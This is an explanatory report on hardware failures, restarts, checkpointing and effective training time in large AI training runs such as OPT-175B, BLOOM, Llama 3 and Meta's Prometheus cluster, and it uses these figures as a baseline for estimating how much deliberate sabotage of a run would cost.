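# Hardware failures and interruptions in large AI training runs as a baseline for judging sabotage

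## How a training run is interrupted and how the lost time is counted

Training a large AI model is one long computation spread over thousands of specialised chips, which run together for weeks or months. These chips, called accelerators, are either graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly from Nvidia, or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). They sit in servers, called hosts, usually eight to a host. With so many parts, something often breaks. Memory develops errors, cables and switches fail, and software crashes. A large run may stop several times a day without any sabotage.

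These ordinary failures are relevant to proposals to deter AI projects by sabotage because the time lost to a deliberate disruption can be compared with the time runs already lose to faults. That comparison requires knowing how often runs stop without sabotage and how much time each stop takes. Operators have published figures for both, but they do not all count the same things.

### Why one fault stops every chip

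Most large runs use synchronous training, in which every accelerator does its share of the arithmetic at each step, exchanges results with the others and updates its part of the model. If one chip fails, the exchange cannot finish and the others sit idle. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) notes that a single GPU failure may require a restart of the entire job. The communication software typically needs a full list of participants at the start, so after a failure every chip, including the healthy ones, must set up its connections again (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, 2026).

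A run on more chips therefore stops more often. If each chip fails independently and at a fixed rate, doubling the number of chips halves the average time between stops. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) checked this relationship against 11 months of records from two Meta clusters and found that it held well for jobs of more than 32 GPUs.

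The training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model, the internal state of the algorithm that adjusts it, and the run's place in the training data. Checkpoints are large. For Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters from the AI company Reflection, each full checkpoint in the main training stage took up 7.7 terabytes, and the software saved one every 250 steps, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A stopped run restarts from its last checkpoint and repeats the steps it had done since, which is called rework. If faults occur at random, the average rework is half the interval between checkpoints, or 30 minutes if the software saves every hour. Saving more often reduces rework but can slow the training itself, and engineers have formulas for the interval that best balances the two.

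### From the fault to new progress

An interruption begins with a fault, and the time it takes to detect the fault depends mostly on whether it produces an error message. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection takes around 60 seconds when there is a message. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, also sees many jobs that hang. A hung job writes nothing to its logs, so systems that rely on those logs detect the problem only when a timer runs out, which can take 30 or 60 minutes. At Reflection, a bug in Nvidia's communication library meant that a broken network card left the job stalled until a watchdog program killed it.

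The next step is diagnosis, the search for the faulty host. Wan and colleagues report that this takes 2 to 15 minutes for faults with clear error messages, but their engineers needed more than an hour and a half to diagnose one communication hang by hand. ByteDance's system now often removes a whole group of suspect hosts instead of searching for the exact ones, for instance eight when only one or two are faulty. The company reasons that taking a few healthy machines out of service wastes less computing time than leaving thousands of GPUs idle.

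The operator then replaces the faulty host and restarts the job. A hot spare, which is a working host kept idle, can replace it almost at once; without one, the cluster's scheduler has to assign the job a new machine. The software then starts on every host, the chips reconnect and the checkpoint loads. The first training step is also slow because the software must prepare its data and compile code. In this report, restart time is the time from the decision to restart until the run makes new progress, excluding rework.

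The cost of one interruption is then a sum:

lost time = detection + diagnosis + restart + rework

With invented figures, 2 minutes of detection, 5 of diagnosis, 8 of restart and 15 of rework come to half an hour. A planned stop is cheaper. It needs no detection or diagnosis, and if the engineers save a checkpoint just before it, there is no rework either. (ByteDance's engineers sometimes choose to repeat some steps anyway, to check that a change to the code has not altered the results.)

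Published breakdowns rarely follow these four terms exactly. Beam's main training stage lasted 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs and went through 103 recoveries. The median time to the first resumed step was 9.7 minutes, which Reflection splits into 5.5 minutes for detection, shutdown and rescheduling and 4.2 minutes for starting the training program. Reflection doesn't list diagnosis separately, and the median excludes rework. The run's totals suggest a much higher average loss. Reflection spent 77.0% of the 21.9 days on steps that it kept, and it used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days. That leaves about 80 hours lost, or an average of about 47 minutes per recovery. The difference between this average and the 9.7-minute median must come from rework and from a minority of stops that lasted far longer than the median.

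### Mean time between interruptions

The mean time between interruptions (MTBI) is the average running time from one stop to the next. In hours of clock time it describes a single job of a particular size. To compare jobs of different sizes, multiply it by the number of accelerators. Suppose that 10,000 GPUs stop every 5 hours:

10,000 GPUs × 5 hours = 50,000 GPU-hours per interruption

Dividing this figure by the number of GPUs gives the clock time between interruptions. At the same rate, a job on 20,000 GPUs would stop every two and a half hours and one on 100,000 GPUs every half hour. Beam had 103 recoveries in the 20.2 days that remain after subtracting the time the cluster spent on other uses, an average of one every 4.7 hours, or about every 29,000 GPU-hours.

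Other operators count interruptions by server. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, 1,000 servers supply 192,000 GPU-hours a day, so the rate is one interruption per 83,000 GPU-hours. This conversion assumes that the rate stays the same as the job grows, which may not hold. They put the time between failures at 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, or 30,000 GPU-hours, while scaling up from the smaller job would have predicted roughly 50 minutes.

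The average time between interruptions also depends on what counts as an interruption. Over 54 days of Llama 3 training, Meta recorded 466 stops, of which 47 were planned and 419 unexpected. The average is 2.8 hours counting all the stops and 3.1 hours counting only the unexpected ones. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, which works out to one about every 4 hours. Wan and colleagues cite 2.78 hours as Meta's interval between *hardware* failures, but getting that figure requires counting every stop, including the planned ones. *TrainMover* (2024), which presents a system for keeping jobs running through interruptions, uses a wider definition that includes slowdowns even when the job never stops.

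### Effective training time and goodput

Effective training time is the share of elapsed time in which a run makes new progress. If a run loses half an hour in every 5 hours, its effective training time is 90%. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* defines the measure only as time spent on useful training divided by elapsed time, and reports more than 90%.

This ratio depends on whether the time between failures includes recovery. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a synchronous job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and need 10 of those minutes to recover, which leaves 8 minutes of training, or 44%. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on faster recovery, models training as a failure-free stretch of average length followed by a separate disruption. On that model, the same two numbers give 18 minutes of training in every 28, or 64%. Neither percentage accounts for rework, because the 10 minutes cover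 only replacing the GPU, reconnecting, loading and the slow first step.

Goodput is the operators' broader word for useful output, and its meaning shifts from one company to the next. Google's version, which Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025) set out in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, multiplies three fractions:

- Scheduling goodput is the time during which a job has all the chips it needs at once, divided by the fleet's total capacity in chip-time.
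- Runtime goodput is the share of that allocated time which produces progress saved in a checkpoint. Work lost after the last checkpoint does not count.
- Program goodput is the time the computation would take at the chips' theoretical peak speed, divided by the time it actually takes.

Of the three fractions, runtime goodput is the closest to effective training time. If it is 90% and the other two are 95% and 50%, the product is 43%, so the same operation could accurately report its goodput as either 90% or 43%. Kokolis and colleagues use "goodput" for the productive work a whole cluster does per unit of time. Reflection uses it for the share of a single run's elapsed time spent on steps that remain in the final model.

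### Why two companies' percentages may not match

One disagreement is over whether time spent waiting in the scheduler's queue counts as lost. Kokolis and colleagues count it, which makes sense on a research cluster where many teams compete for machines, but they ignore failures in the users' own code. *LayerCheck* (2026), a paper on checkpointing methods, divides training time by the sum of training, checkpointing and recovery time, so it counts the time spent saving checkpoints as lost but leaves out queueing.

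Rework can also go uncounted as lost time, because repeated steps still count as computation. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report states that the TPUs spent 93.4% of the run's time on computation, but that about 4.5% of the computed steps were replays, or rollbacks that engineers made while debugging the model. Without those steps, roughly 89% of the run's time went to new progress.

Idle spare machines usually don't lower a job's effective training time ratio, because it measures the job's clock time and doesn't count hardware on standby. ByteDance keeps enough hot spares to cover all but the worst 1% of cases, which means four machines for a job on 1,024 hosts. The expense can be much larger elsewhere. Prabhudev and Ketkar, who work for Google Cloud, write in *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* that companies can end up buying 10–20% more hardware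 than they need as a buffer. That range may be too high, since Google Cloud sells reliability as an alternative.

A single slow GPU can hold back thousands of others without stopping the run, and effective training time does not capture this loss. Operators track speed with a separate measure, model FLOPs utilization (MFU), which compares the arithmetic that the model needed per second with the hardware's theoretical peak. Some newer systems are designed to continue on the remaining chips when a group of chips fails, so the run loses output but hardly any clock time. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) counts steps on a reduced number of chips as a loss of goodput, which a definition based only on whether the run is progressing would miss.

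The share of time lost also depends on the length of the job, even on identical machines. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta job that lasted 151.5 minutes, of which startup took 51 minutes, or 34%. In a three-week language-model run, the same 51 minutes would be 0.2%.

Beam shows how much such choices can change the result for one run. Reflection published the 92.3% and the 77.0% below, and the other rows are calculated from its figures.

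| What counts | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Only the last 3.4 days, after a batch of fixes | 92.3% |
| The whole run, leaving out the 1.7 days of other use | about 83% |
| The whole run, with the other use counted as lost | 77.0% |
| The same, with slow running after restarts also counted as lost | about 66% |
| The same, with spare GPUs also counted as lost | about 59% |

After a typical restart, Beam took 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed. This slow running, in the fourth row, lowered the average MFU from 21% in steady operation to 18%. The last row overstates the loss, because the 8 of 72 GPUs in each rack that Reflection left out of the main job ran lower-priority work until the main job needed them.

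ByteDance reports an effective training time of up to 97% for a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs, compared with 77.0% for Beam. The 97% is the peak of a running average, while the 77.0% covers a whole run and includes days when the cluster was doing something else. Part of the 20-point gap is probably still a real difference in reliability, since Reflection's own fixes raised its figure so sharply. For a comparison with sabotage, the number of stops and the minutes lost at each are safer to use than either percentage, because a deliberate stop adds to a run's calendar time however effective training time is defined.

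## Engineers' logbooks: OPT-175B and BLOOM, 2021–2022

OPT-175B and BLOOM were among the first large language models whose builders published the day-to-day problems of training along with the model. Meta trained OPT-175B (175 billion parameters) at the end of 2021. BigScience, which *BLOOM* (BigScience Workshop, 2024) describes as a collaboration of hundreds of researchers, began training BLOOM (176 billion) in March 2022. Meta released its full logbook and, in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, presented this as part of publishing the model responsibly. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists one older public logbook, BigScience's chronicle of the 2021 experiments that led up to BLOOM.

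### OPT-175B: more than 100 hosts replaced in two months

Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 Nvidia A100 GPUs in 124 hosts of eight. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team removed more than 100 hosts from the job. At a manual restart, the engineers paused the run and tested the hosts to find the faulty ones.

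Zhang and colleagues also estimate that hardware failures caused 70 or more automatic restarts. They subtracted the number of manual restarts from the number of hosts removed, which assumes that each restart removed one host. The true number could be lower if the engineers sometimes removed several hosts at once, or higher if some crashes cleared up without any replacement.

Taken at face value, the two numbers add up to about 105 hardware restarts in some 60 days, or one every 14 hours and roughly one per 14,000 GPU-hours. Beam, the 2026 run described above, stopped about half as often per GPU-hour (one recovery per 29,000), even though its count covers every cause, not just hardware.

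The logbook is 114 pages long. A reader on the fast.ai forum summed it up in *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook* as months of round-the-clock work for nine people. With that staffing, the length of a stop depended partly on how quickly the engineer on duty could run and interpret the tests.

At several points the engineers restarted the run because the model's loss, the measure of its prediction error, had begun to rise, not because hardware had failed. The run could recover if they went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model. The most recent checkpoint might have been saved after the trouble started, so they looked for one at which the internal indicators were still healthy and after which the model's internal signals would shrink rather than grow. Such a restart can therefore repeat more work than one after a hardware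 crash.

The team also tried fixes during the run. It switched to a simpler training algorithm, saw progress stall and switched back. It also moved to a newer version of the Megatron training software, which made the run faster. These changes took calendar time but are not included in the count of hardware restarts.

### The dispute over OPT-175B's lost time

Secondary sources give different figures for how much of the two months Meta lost. Glenn K. Lockwood's web page *OPT-175B* puts the job's uptime at between 51.7% and 58.9%, which implies a loss of at least 41%. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei paper about recovering from failures in systems that serve models to users, reports that 56% of the training time went on dealing with failures. It cites a survey for this figure, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (Duan, Zhang and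 colleagues, 2024).

Lockwood's range is a calculation and not a tally of stops. He took the total arithmetic from Meta's final update on the run, 4.30 × 10²³ operations, and divided it by the speed of the GPUs, 147 trillion operations per second each. With the 992 GPUs in the paper, the sum is:

4.30 × 10²³ ÷ (992 × 147 × 10¹²) = 2.95 million seconds, or 34.1 days

That agrees with the 34 to 35 days in *Lessons from OPT logbook*, another reader's notes. Lockwood's upper figure corresponds to 33 days, which fits the 1,024 GPUs that some accounts give. The calendar time is less certain. The run went from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, or 63 days inclusive, but Susan Zhang, the OPT paper's first author, has said it trained for 56 days. Lockwood notes he has not searched the logbook for the missing week.

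The 56% may come from a similar calculation with a smaller total. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and computes them again later, which raises the arithmetic from about 6 operations per parameter per token to about 8. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Meta's learning-rate schedule covered 300 billion tokens. At 8 operations, 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens come to 4.2 × 10²³, close to Meta's total. At 6 they come to 3.15 × 10²³. Dividing each total by the same GPU speed gives very different results:

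| Arithmetic counted | Days of computing | Share of 56 days | Share of 63 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's total, which fits 8 operations | 34.1 | 61% | 54% |
| Total at 6 operations | 25.0 | 45% | 40% |

The first row is the better estimate if Meta's speed of 147 trillion includes the repeated arithmetic. Meta's total appears to include it, and the speed most likely does too. In that case, failures could not have taken 56% of the calendar time, because only 25 to 28 days would have remained for 34 days of computing. The second row leaves 55% of the 56 days unused, almost exactly the disputed figure, but it would be correct only if the speed left out the repeated arithmetic.

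Lockwood's 59% is therefore roughly right, but it is closer to effective training time than to uptime, because it leaves out rework. It is probably also a little low, because the 147 trillion that Zhang and colleagues report is the highest speed the GPUs reached. At a lower average speed, the same work would have taken up more of the two months.

Hardware does not account for all of the remaining time either, because some of it was lost to the diverging model and the experiments meant to fix it. Dividing all 22 to 29 lost days among the 105 restarts gives five to seven hours each, so the average loss per hardware stop was probably smaller. For comparison, Beam lost about 47 minutes per recovery.

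### BLOOM: cheap crashes and expensive hangs

BLOOM ran on 384 A100 GPUs in 48 hosts of Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French government. The run could not continue on fewer than 48 hosts. BigScience kept four more in reserve, as many as ByteDance keeps for a job on 1,024 hosts.

Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, the engineers' own account, reports one or two GPU failures a week on what was then a new cluster. That is one failure per 32,000 to 65,000 GPU-hours, a much lower rate than OPT-175B's. The software saved a checkpoint every three hours, so each crash meant repeating an average of an hour and a half of work. Over the first 109 days, these figures imply 16 to 31 crashes and one to two days of repeated work.

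According to BigScience's working notes, *tr11 176B ML*, the team initially saved a checkpoint every 250 steps. This was acceptable early on, when each step used little data and finished quickly. At full size, a step took about two minutes, so checkpoints were about eight hours apart. After the team lost several hours of work to a crash one night, an engineer proposed saving every four hours instead. The team later settled on every 100 steps, or about three hours.

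Saving a checkpoint took about 40 seconds, less than 0.4% of the three-hour interval between saves. Storage was the bigger constraint, since a full checkpoint took up 2.3 terabytes. The team kept the latest 15 to 20 in case it discovered a problem and had to go back. These recent copies alone took up 35 to 46 terabytes, and someone had to delete older ones every day or two.

The longest stops came from software and storage. The run was down for 5 to 10 hours several times. Hugging Face attributes some of these outages to full disks and others to a deadlock in PyTorch, the framework underneath the training code, in which processes wait for one another indefinitely and the job hangs. Each of these outages took as much time as redoing the work lost in three to seven GPU crashes.

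On 18 May 2022, one of these deadlocks froze the run while it was testing the model on data held back from training, as had happened before. stas00 (2022), in *[valid] deadlock workaround*, wrote that a tool for inspecting the stuck processes worked perfectly this time. Another engineer, Daniel Hesslow, traced the hang to the data-loading code, where PyTorch's developers had supposedly already fixed the same bug. The team worked around it by turning off parallel data loading during these tests, but left it on during training, where turning it off would have slowed the run by about 3%. The run was already using the change when stas00 posted it that day, and the formal review finished on 31 May.

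### Who was awake, and which faults came back

Some of BLOOM's engineers lived in Europe and others on the west coast of Canada, so their working hours covered most of the day. They did not carry pagers, but someone watched the run at weekends. They automated recovery from most hardware crashes. An hourly check sent an email if the job was neither running nor waiting to run, so a failed restart could go unnoticed for up to an hour if nobody was watching.

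Jean Zay's job scheduler allowed only the person who had started a job to stop it, so a colleague who spotted trouble at night might be unable to stop it. The team wrote a workaround in which the training program checked for a particular file before every step and, if the file was there, saved a checkpoint and quit. Hugging Face reports that this worked for 90% of the issues. When a job did not exit, it could take another 15 minutes or so to time out.

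Faults could also repeat. BigScience warned its on-call staff that after a GPU failure the scheduler might assign the same broken host to the next job, which would crash too. The notes include a command for excluding a bad host, but when the engineers wrote them they had no way to tell which host was bad. One broken GPU could thus cause several restarts, which a table of totals would count as separate failures, overstating how often hardware broke. This also matters for judging sabotage, because a fault that the operator can't locate may stop a run repeatedly.

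### Why BLOOM lost less time than OPT-175B

By 28 June 2022, 109 days after training began, BLOOM had completed one pass through its training data. At the speed recorded on that date, the same work would have taken 94 days without a break, or 86% of the elapsed time. BigScience began with small batches of data, which used the GPUs inefficiently, and expected this phase to run at about half speed. That would explain perhaps six of the other 15 days. Stops, tests and checkpoints account for the rest.

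The total computing time that the French agency GENCI published for BLOOM cannot settle the matter, because it almost certainly includes time when the GPUs were reserved for BLOOM but idle. The total is 1,082,990 GPU-hours, or 117.5 days on 384 GPUs, but only 115 days passed between the start of the run and 4 July, when BigScience halved the number of hosts.

BLOOM had an advantage over OPT-175B partly because it suffered fewer hardware failures, and probably also because it used a different number format. Meta stored OPT's weights in FP16, a 16-bit format that cannot hold values above about 65,000. In 2021, BigScience spent months trying to train a 104-billion-parameter model in the same format, but gave up because it kept diverging. It then trained BLOOM in BF16, which is less precise but covers the same range as ordinary 32-bit numbers. Hugging Face credits the change with turning "a potential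 nightmare into a relatively smooth process". BLOOM's engineers therefore avoided most of the restarts that OPT's engineers had to make when training became unstable.

BigScience also allowed for downtime when it chose the size of the model and the amount of data, and it finished in the time it had estimated. It still had computing time left after the first pass through the data, so it kept training. A few more days of outages would have used up this spare time before they delayed the model, and sabotage could have the same effect on any project that builds in spare time.

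Neither run gives a failure rate that can safely be applied to a modern cluster. At OPT's rate, a job on 16,000 GPUs would stop about every 50 minutes, whereas Llama 3 averaged 3.1 hours between unexpected stops at that size. At BLOOM's rate, the job would stop every two to four hours, which is closer, but that rate is based on a few dozen failures at most and counts only GPU failures. Some faults also appear only above a certain size. BLOOM's software hung under certain conditions on 40 or more hosts, which the engineers had not seen in smaller tests, and they had to find a workaround before the real run could begin.

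## Reports on single runs of more than 10,000 GPUs: Llama 3 to Prometheus

OPT-175B and BLOOM were each trained on fewer than 1,000 GPUs. Meta has since published reliability figures for much larger jobs, starting with Llama 3 in 2024. In 2026 it added figures for a job on about 32,000 GPUs and for the first runs on Prometheus, its new cluster in Ohio. These reports give totals and averages instead of a day-by-day account, so the time lost at each stop has to be calculated.

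### Llama 3: an unexpected stop every three hours

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Its reliability figures cover 54 days of that run. If all the GPUs worked on the job throughout, they supplied 21.2 million GPU-hours:

21.2 million GPU-hours ÷ 419 unexpected stops = about 51,000 GPU-hours per stop

Including the 47 planned stops lowers this to 46,000. Both figures would be lower if some of the 54 days fell in the stage of training that used only 8,192 GPUs.

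*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports effective training time above 90%, so the run lost less than 130 of the 1,296 hours. The average loss was at most 17 minutes per stop if planned and unexpected stops lost the same amount of time, or 19 minutes per unexpected stop if the planned ones lost none. The true average is probably lower, because the 130 hours may also include pauses for saving checkpoints. It could be higher if Meta counted repeated steps as useful training, which its definition does not rule out.

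Software handled nearly all of these stops. Meta modified its communication library to detect stalls that produce no error code and time out automatically. Meta also used PyTorch's built-in recorder, which logs recent exchanges between GPUs, so engineers could see where a job had stuck.

Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days. Meta does not report how long those three stops lasted, and they could have been much longer than the average. If each had taken ten hours, the other 463 stops could still have averaged up to 13 minutes. Sabotage that the software could not diagnose would resemble those three stops more than the rest.

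The run also avoided one of OPT-175B's main problems, unstable training. Meta saw few sudden jumps in the model's loss and never had to intervene to correct divergence.

Other accounts give a shorter time between stops. Lockwood lists 2.5 hours for Llama 3 in a table of training runs and supercomputers. He appears to have divided the productive 90% of the 54 days by all 466 stops. Dividing the same hours by the 419 unexpected stops gives 2.78 hours. This is a second possible origin, besides counting the planned stops, for the interval that Wan and colleagues cite.

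### What broke during Llama 3

Meta sorted the 419 unexpected stops by cause. The table combines the smallest categories and corrects one percentage.

| Cause | Stops | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory (HBM3) | 72 | 17.2% |
| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
| GPU on-chip memory (SRAM) | 19 | 4.5% |
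| GPU system processor | 17 | 4.1% |
| Network card | 7 | 1.7% |
| Communication timeout, cause unknown | 7 | 1.7% |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1.4% |
| GPU thermal interface or sensor | 6 | 1.4% |
| Solid-state drive | 3 | 0.7% |
| Power supply | 3 | 0.7% |
| Chassis, expansion board, CPU, system memory (2 each) | 8 | 1.9% |
| Other dependency | 2 | 0.5% |

In the first row, Meta printed the correct count, 148, but the wrong percentage, 30.1%. The counts add up to exactly 419, and every other printed percentage matches its count divided by 419, but the printed percentages add up to only 95%. The mistake carried over into Meta's statement that GPU problems caused 58.7% of unexpected stops, which is the sum of the printed percentages for the six GPU rows. The counts for those rows add up to 268, or 64% of the total. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, repeated both the 148 and the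 30.1%.

Meta attributes 78% of the stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, but seems not to have counted broken switches and cables as hardware. The 78% matches the 328 stops that remain after leaving out software bugs, the other dependency failures and the network. Including the network raises the share to 87%, which is a better figure for comparison with physical sabotage because a saboteur could damage a cable as well as a server. Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani (2026), in *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*, give hardware's share of Llama 3's interruptions as more than 70%, which fits the same 328 stops divided by all 466 interruptions.

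The distinction between planned and unexpected stops is also unclear. Meta writes that automated maintenance interrupted training at least once a day, but 47 planned stops in 54 days is less than one a day. Adding the 32 stops for unplanned host maintenance gives about 1.5 a day, so the daily figure probably includes both.

### A job on 32,000 GPUs: fewer faults and shorter stops

The job that Salpekar and colleagues describe used about twice as many GPUs. It may have been the training run for Llama 4 Behemoth, since Quirk and colleagues report that that run also used 32,000 H100s.

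At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a job on 4,000 servers stops about nine times a day, or once every 2.6 hours. It stops more often per hour than the smaller Llama 3 run did, but about 40% less often per GPU-hour, with one interruption every 83,000 GPU-hours compared with every 51,000 for Llama 3.

The run's effective training time was 95–97%, so it lost between 43 and 72 minutes a day. With nine stops a day, it lost roughly 5 to 8 minutes per stop, less than half the upper limit for Llama 3.

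Five to eight minutes is very little for detection, diagnosis, restart and rework together. Meta's later system for about 100,000 GPUs saves a full checkpoint every 100 steps, and each step takes about 20 seconds. At that interval, rework alone would average nearly 17 minutes. Either the 32,000-GPU job saved much more often, or its effective training time leaves out rework. More frequent saving is plausible, since Quirk and colleagues assume a checkpoint every 250 seconds when they model Meta's clusters, which would cut the average rework to about two minutes.

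Diagnosis had also become faster. Meta's diagnostic tool collects records from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds. If the job hangs, the tool identifies the operations blocking the rest, then the GPUs holding up those operations. A full analysis takes less than 5 seconds.

Salpekar and colleagues list the causes of 678 unexpected interruptions. At about nine a day, these cover roughly ten weeks of training, or 57 million GPU-hours. The last two columns below use this estimate to compare the rate of each kind of fault with Llama 3's, in interruptions per million GPU-hours.

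| Cause | Stops | Share | Rate | Llama 3 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU high-bandwidth memory (HBM3) | 155 | 22.9% | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| PCIe device | 122 | 18.0% | 2.2 | not listed |
| Communication timeout | 61 | 9.0% | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Faulty GPU compute | 50 | 7.4% | 0.9 | 7.0 |
| Software bug | 48 | 7.1% | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Host maintenance | 42 | 6.2% | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Operating-system kernel fault | 39 | 5.8% | 0.7 | not listed |
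| System reboot | 38 | 5.6% | 0.7 | not listed |
| Numerical error or silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Network switch or cable | 36 | 5.3% | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Solid-state drive | 30 | 4.4% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| GPU on-chip memory (SRAM) | 8 | 1.2% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown | 7 | 1.0% | 0.1 | not listed |
| System memory, cooling, GPU thermal or sensor | 5 | 0.7% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **All causes** | **678** | **100%** | **12.0** | **19.7** |

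GPU memory became the largest single cause because faults in the computing parts of the GPU fell by almost 90%. Memory's share rose from 17% to 23%, even though its rate fell by about a fifth. Salpekar and colleagues credit earlier work on specific kinds of failure and a policy of aggressively isolating malfunctioning GPUs.

The one large new category is faults in PCIe, the standard connection between a server's processor and its GPUs, drives and other devices. Some came from a firmware bug that left drives unable to save data, and others from GPUs that reported errors on the connection. Salpekar and colleagues write that such faults were negligible before, but Llama 3's list has no row for them, so Meta may have recorded some under another name. Even if every PCIe fault in the later job were counted under faulty GPUs, the combined rate would still have dropped from 7.0 to 3.0.

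Salpekar and colleagues also attribute 78% of the interruptions to hardware, the same share as for Llama 3. The rows that name a hardware component, silent corruption or host maintenance add up to only 72%. The other 6 percentage points may be reboots and kernel faults that began in hardware. The equivalent rows for Llama 3 add up to 85%, so hardware's share probably fell even though the reported figure is 78% for both.

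Automation again handled most of the stops. The main exceptions were the 37 numerical errors, which engineers traced to seven hosts after investigations that took hours to days.

### Prometheus: two different interruption rates

Prometheus is far larger than the clusters used for either of these jobs. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several connected buildings, and Meta plans to expand to about a million. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, updated in October 2026, estimates that the site has the computing power of 536,000 H100s. It has fewer physical chips than that because the newer chips are each faster than an H100.

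Meta used the first phase of Prometheus to train its Muse models, including Muse Wonder. Lee and colleagues report about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions during the Muse Wonder runs, rising to more than 54,000 after firmware fixes and other changes. Goodput was above 85% in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text and other data. It was above 90% in reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards successful attempts at tasks.

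The time lost per stop depends on the size of the job. On 100,000 GPUs, a rate of one stop per 47,000 GPU-hours means a stop every 28 minutes. If pretraining lost no more than 15% of its time, each stop took at most about 4 minutes. On 50,000 GPUs, the stops would be 56 minutes apart and each could take up to about 8 minutes. Both estimates assume that the overall interruption rate also holds for pretraining alone and that interruptions caused all the lost goodput.

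A second set of figures looks much worse. According to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), a Russian summary of The Register's report on Meta's post, the first phase began with about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs. Over the following year, Meta cut this to about 11. Since 8,000 GPUs supply 192,000 GPU-hours a day, the lower rate is:

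192,000 GPU-hours ÷ 11 interruptions = about 17,500 GPU-hours per interruption

This is just over a third of 47,000. The definition of an interruption does not obviously explain the gap. ServerNews describes an interruption as almost any fault that forces the work to stop and return to the last checkpoint, and ordinary training jobs fail in the same way.

The daily figure may cover the whole cluster, and the 47,000 only the Muse Wonder runs. The early rate supports this, because a single job on 8,000 GPUs with 1,000 interruptions a day would stop every 86 seconds, too often to make progress. Meta was probably adding up interruptions across many smaller jobs or tests. A rate of 1,000 a day across 111 groups of 72 GPUs is one interruption per group every 2.7 hours, which is believable for new equipment. Prabhudev and Ketkar describe a similarly broad count at Google Cloud that includes terminated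 machines and every interruption to a customer's work that Google can observe.

Meta may also have measured the two rates at different times. ServerNews reports that Meta's targets are two interruptions a day per 8,000 GPUs and 100,000 GPU-hours between interruptions. These targets nearly match, since two a day is one every 96,000 GPU-hours. By the same conversion, one interruption every 47,000 GPU-hours is about four a day. If Meta treats the two measures as equivalent, the 11 a day probably dates from before the Muse Wonder runs, when the cluster was less reliable.

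The matching targets make the difference in timing a somewhat more likely explanation, although both explanations could be partly true. The figure of 47,000 GPU-hours is better for estimating how often a frontier training run stops, because Meta measured it during such runs.

### Why the new cluster was so unreliable at first

Much of the difficulty came from NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. It joined eight GPUs over short distances in the H100 servers but joins 72 in Prometheus, and the cluster has more than 600,000 connections. ServerNews reports that even a small loss of signal quality made links fail and recover repeatedly. Meta responded with continuous monitoring and stress tests that identify weak links before the machines go into service.

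Stopping and starting the job can itself strain the equipment. During Llama 3's training, tens of thousands of GPUs pausing or resuming at the same time could change the data center's power demand by tens of megawatts. On Prometheus, similar surges can overload the power equipment.

Sabotage that caused ten extra interruptions a day per 8,000 GPUs could easily have gone unnoticed at the beginning, when it would have added only 1% to the total. It would have nearly doubled the later rate of 11.

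### Eight spare GPUs in every 72

Meta keeps eight of the 72 GPUs in each NVLink group idle as hot spares, because the failure of one GPU could stop training across the whole group. The job still stops when a GPU fails, but it recovers faster.

This reserve takes up 11% of the GPUs, and Meta's goodput figures almost certainly leave it out. Meta reports goodput of more than 90% for reinforcement learning, but if idle spares counted as lost, goodput could not exceed 64 out of 72, or 89%, assuming those runs also kept eight spares per group. Counting the spares would reduce the 85% for pretraining to about 76%.

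Quirk and colleagues explain the reasoning with a model of a cluster with 1,024 racks of 72 GPUs. Their hardware reliability inputs imply one failure per 38,000 GPU-hours, between the two rates for Prometheus. They compare keeping eight spares in every rack with keeping only whole racks in reserve. Counting idle spares as lost, the share of GPU time spent on productive work is almost the same, at 68.5% with spares in each rack and 68.8% without.

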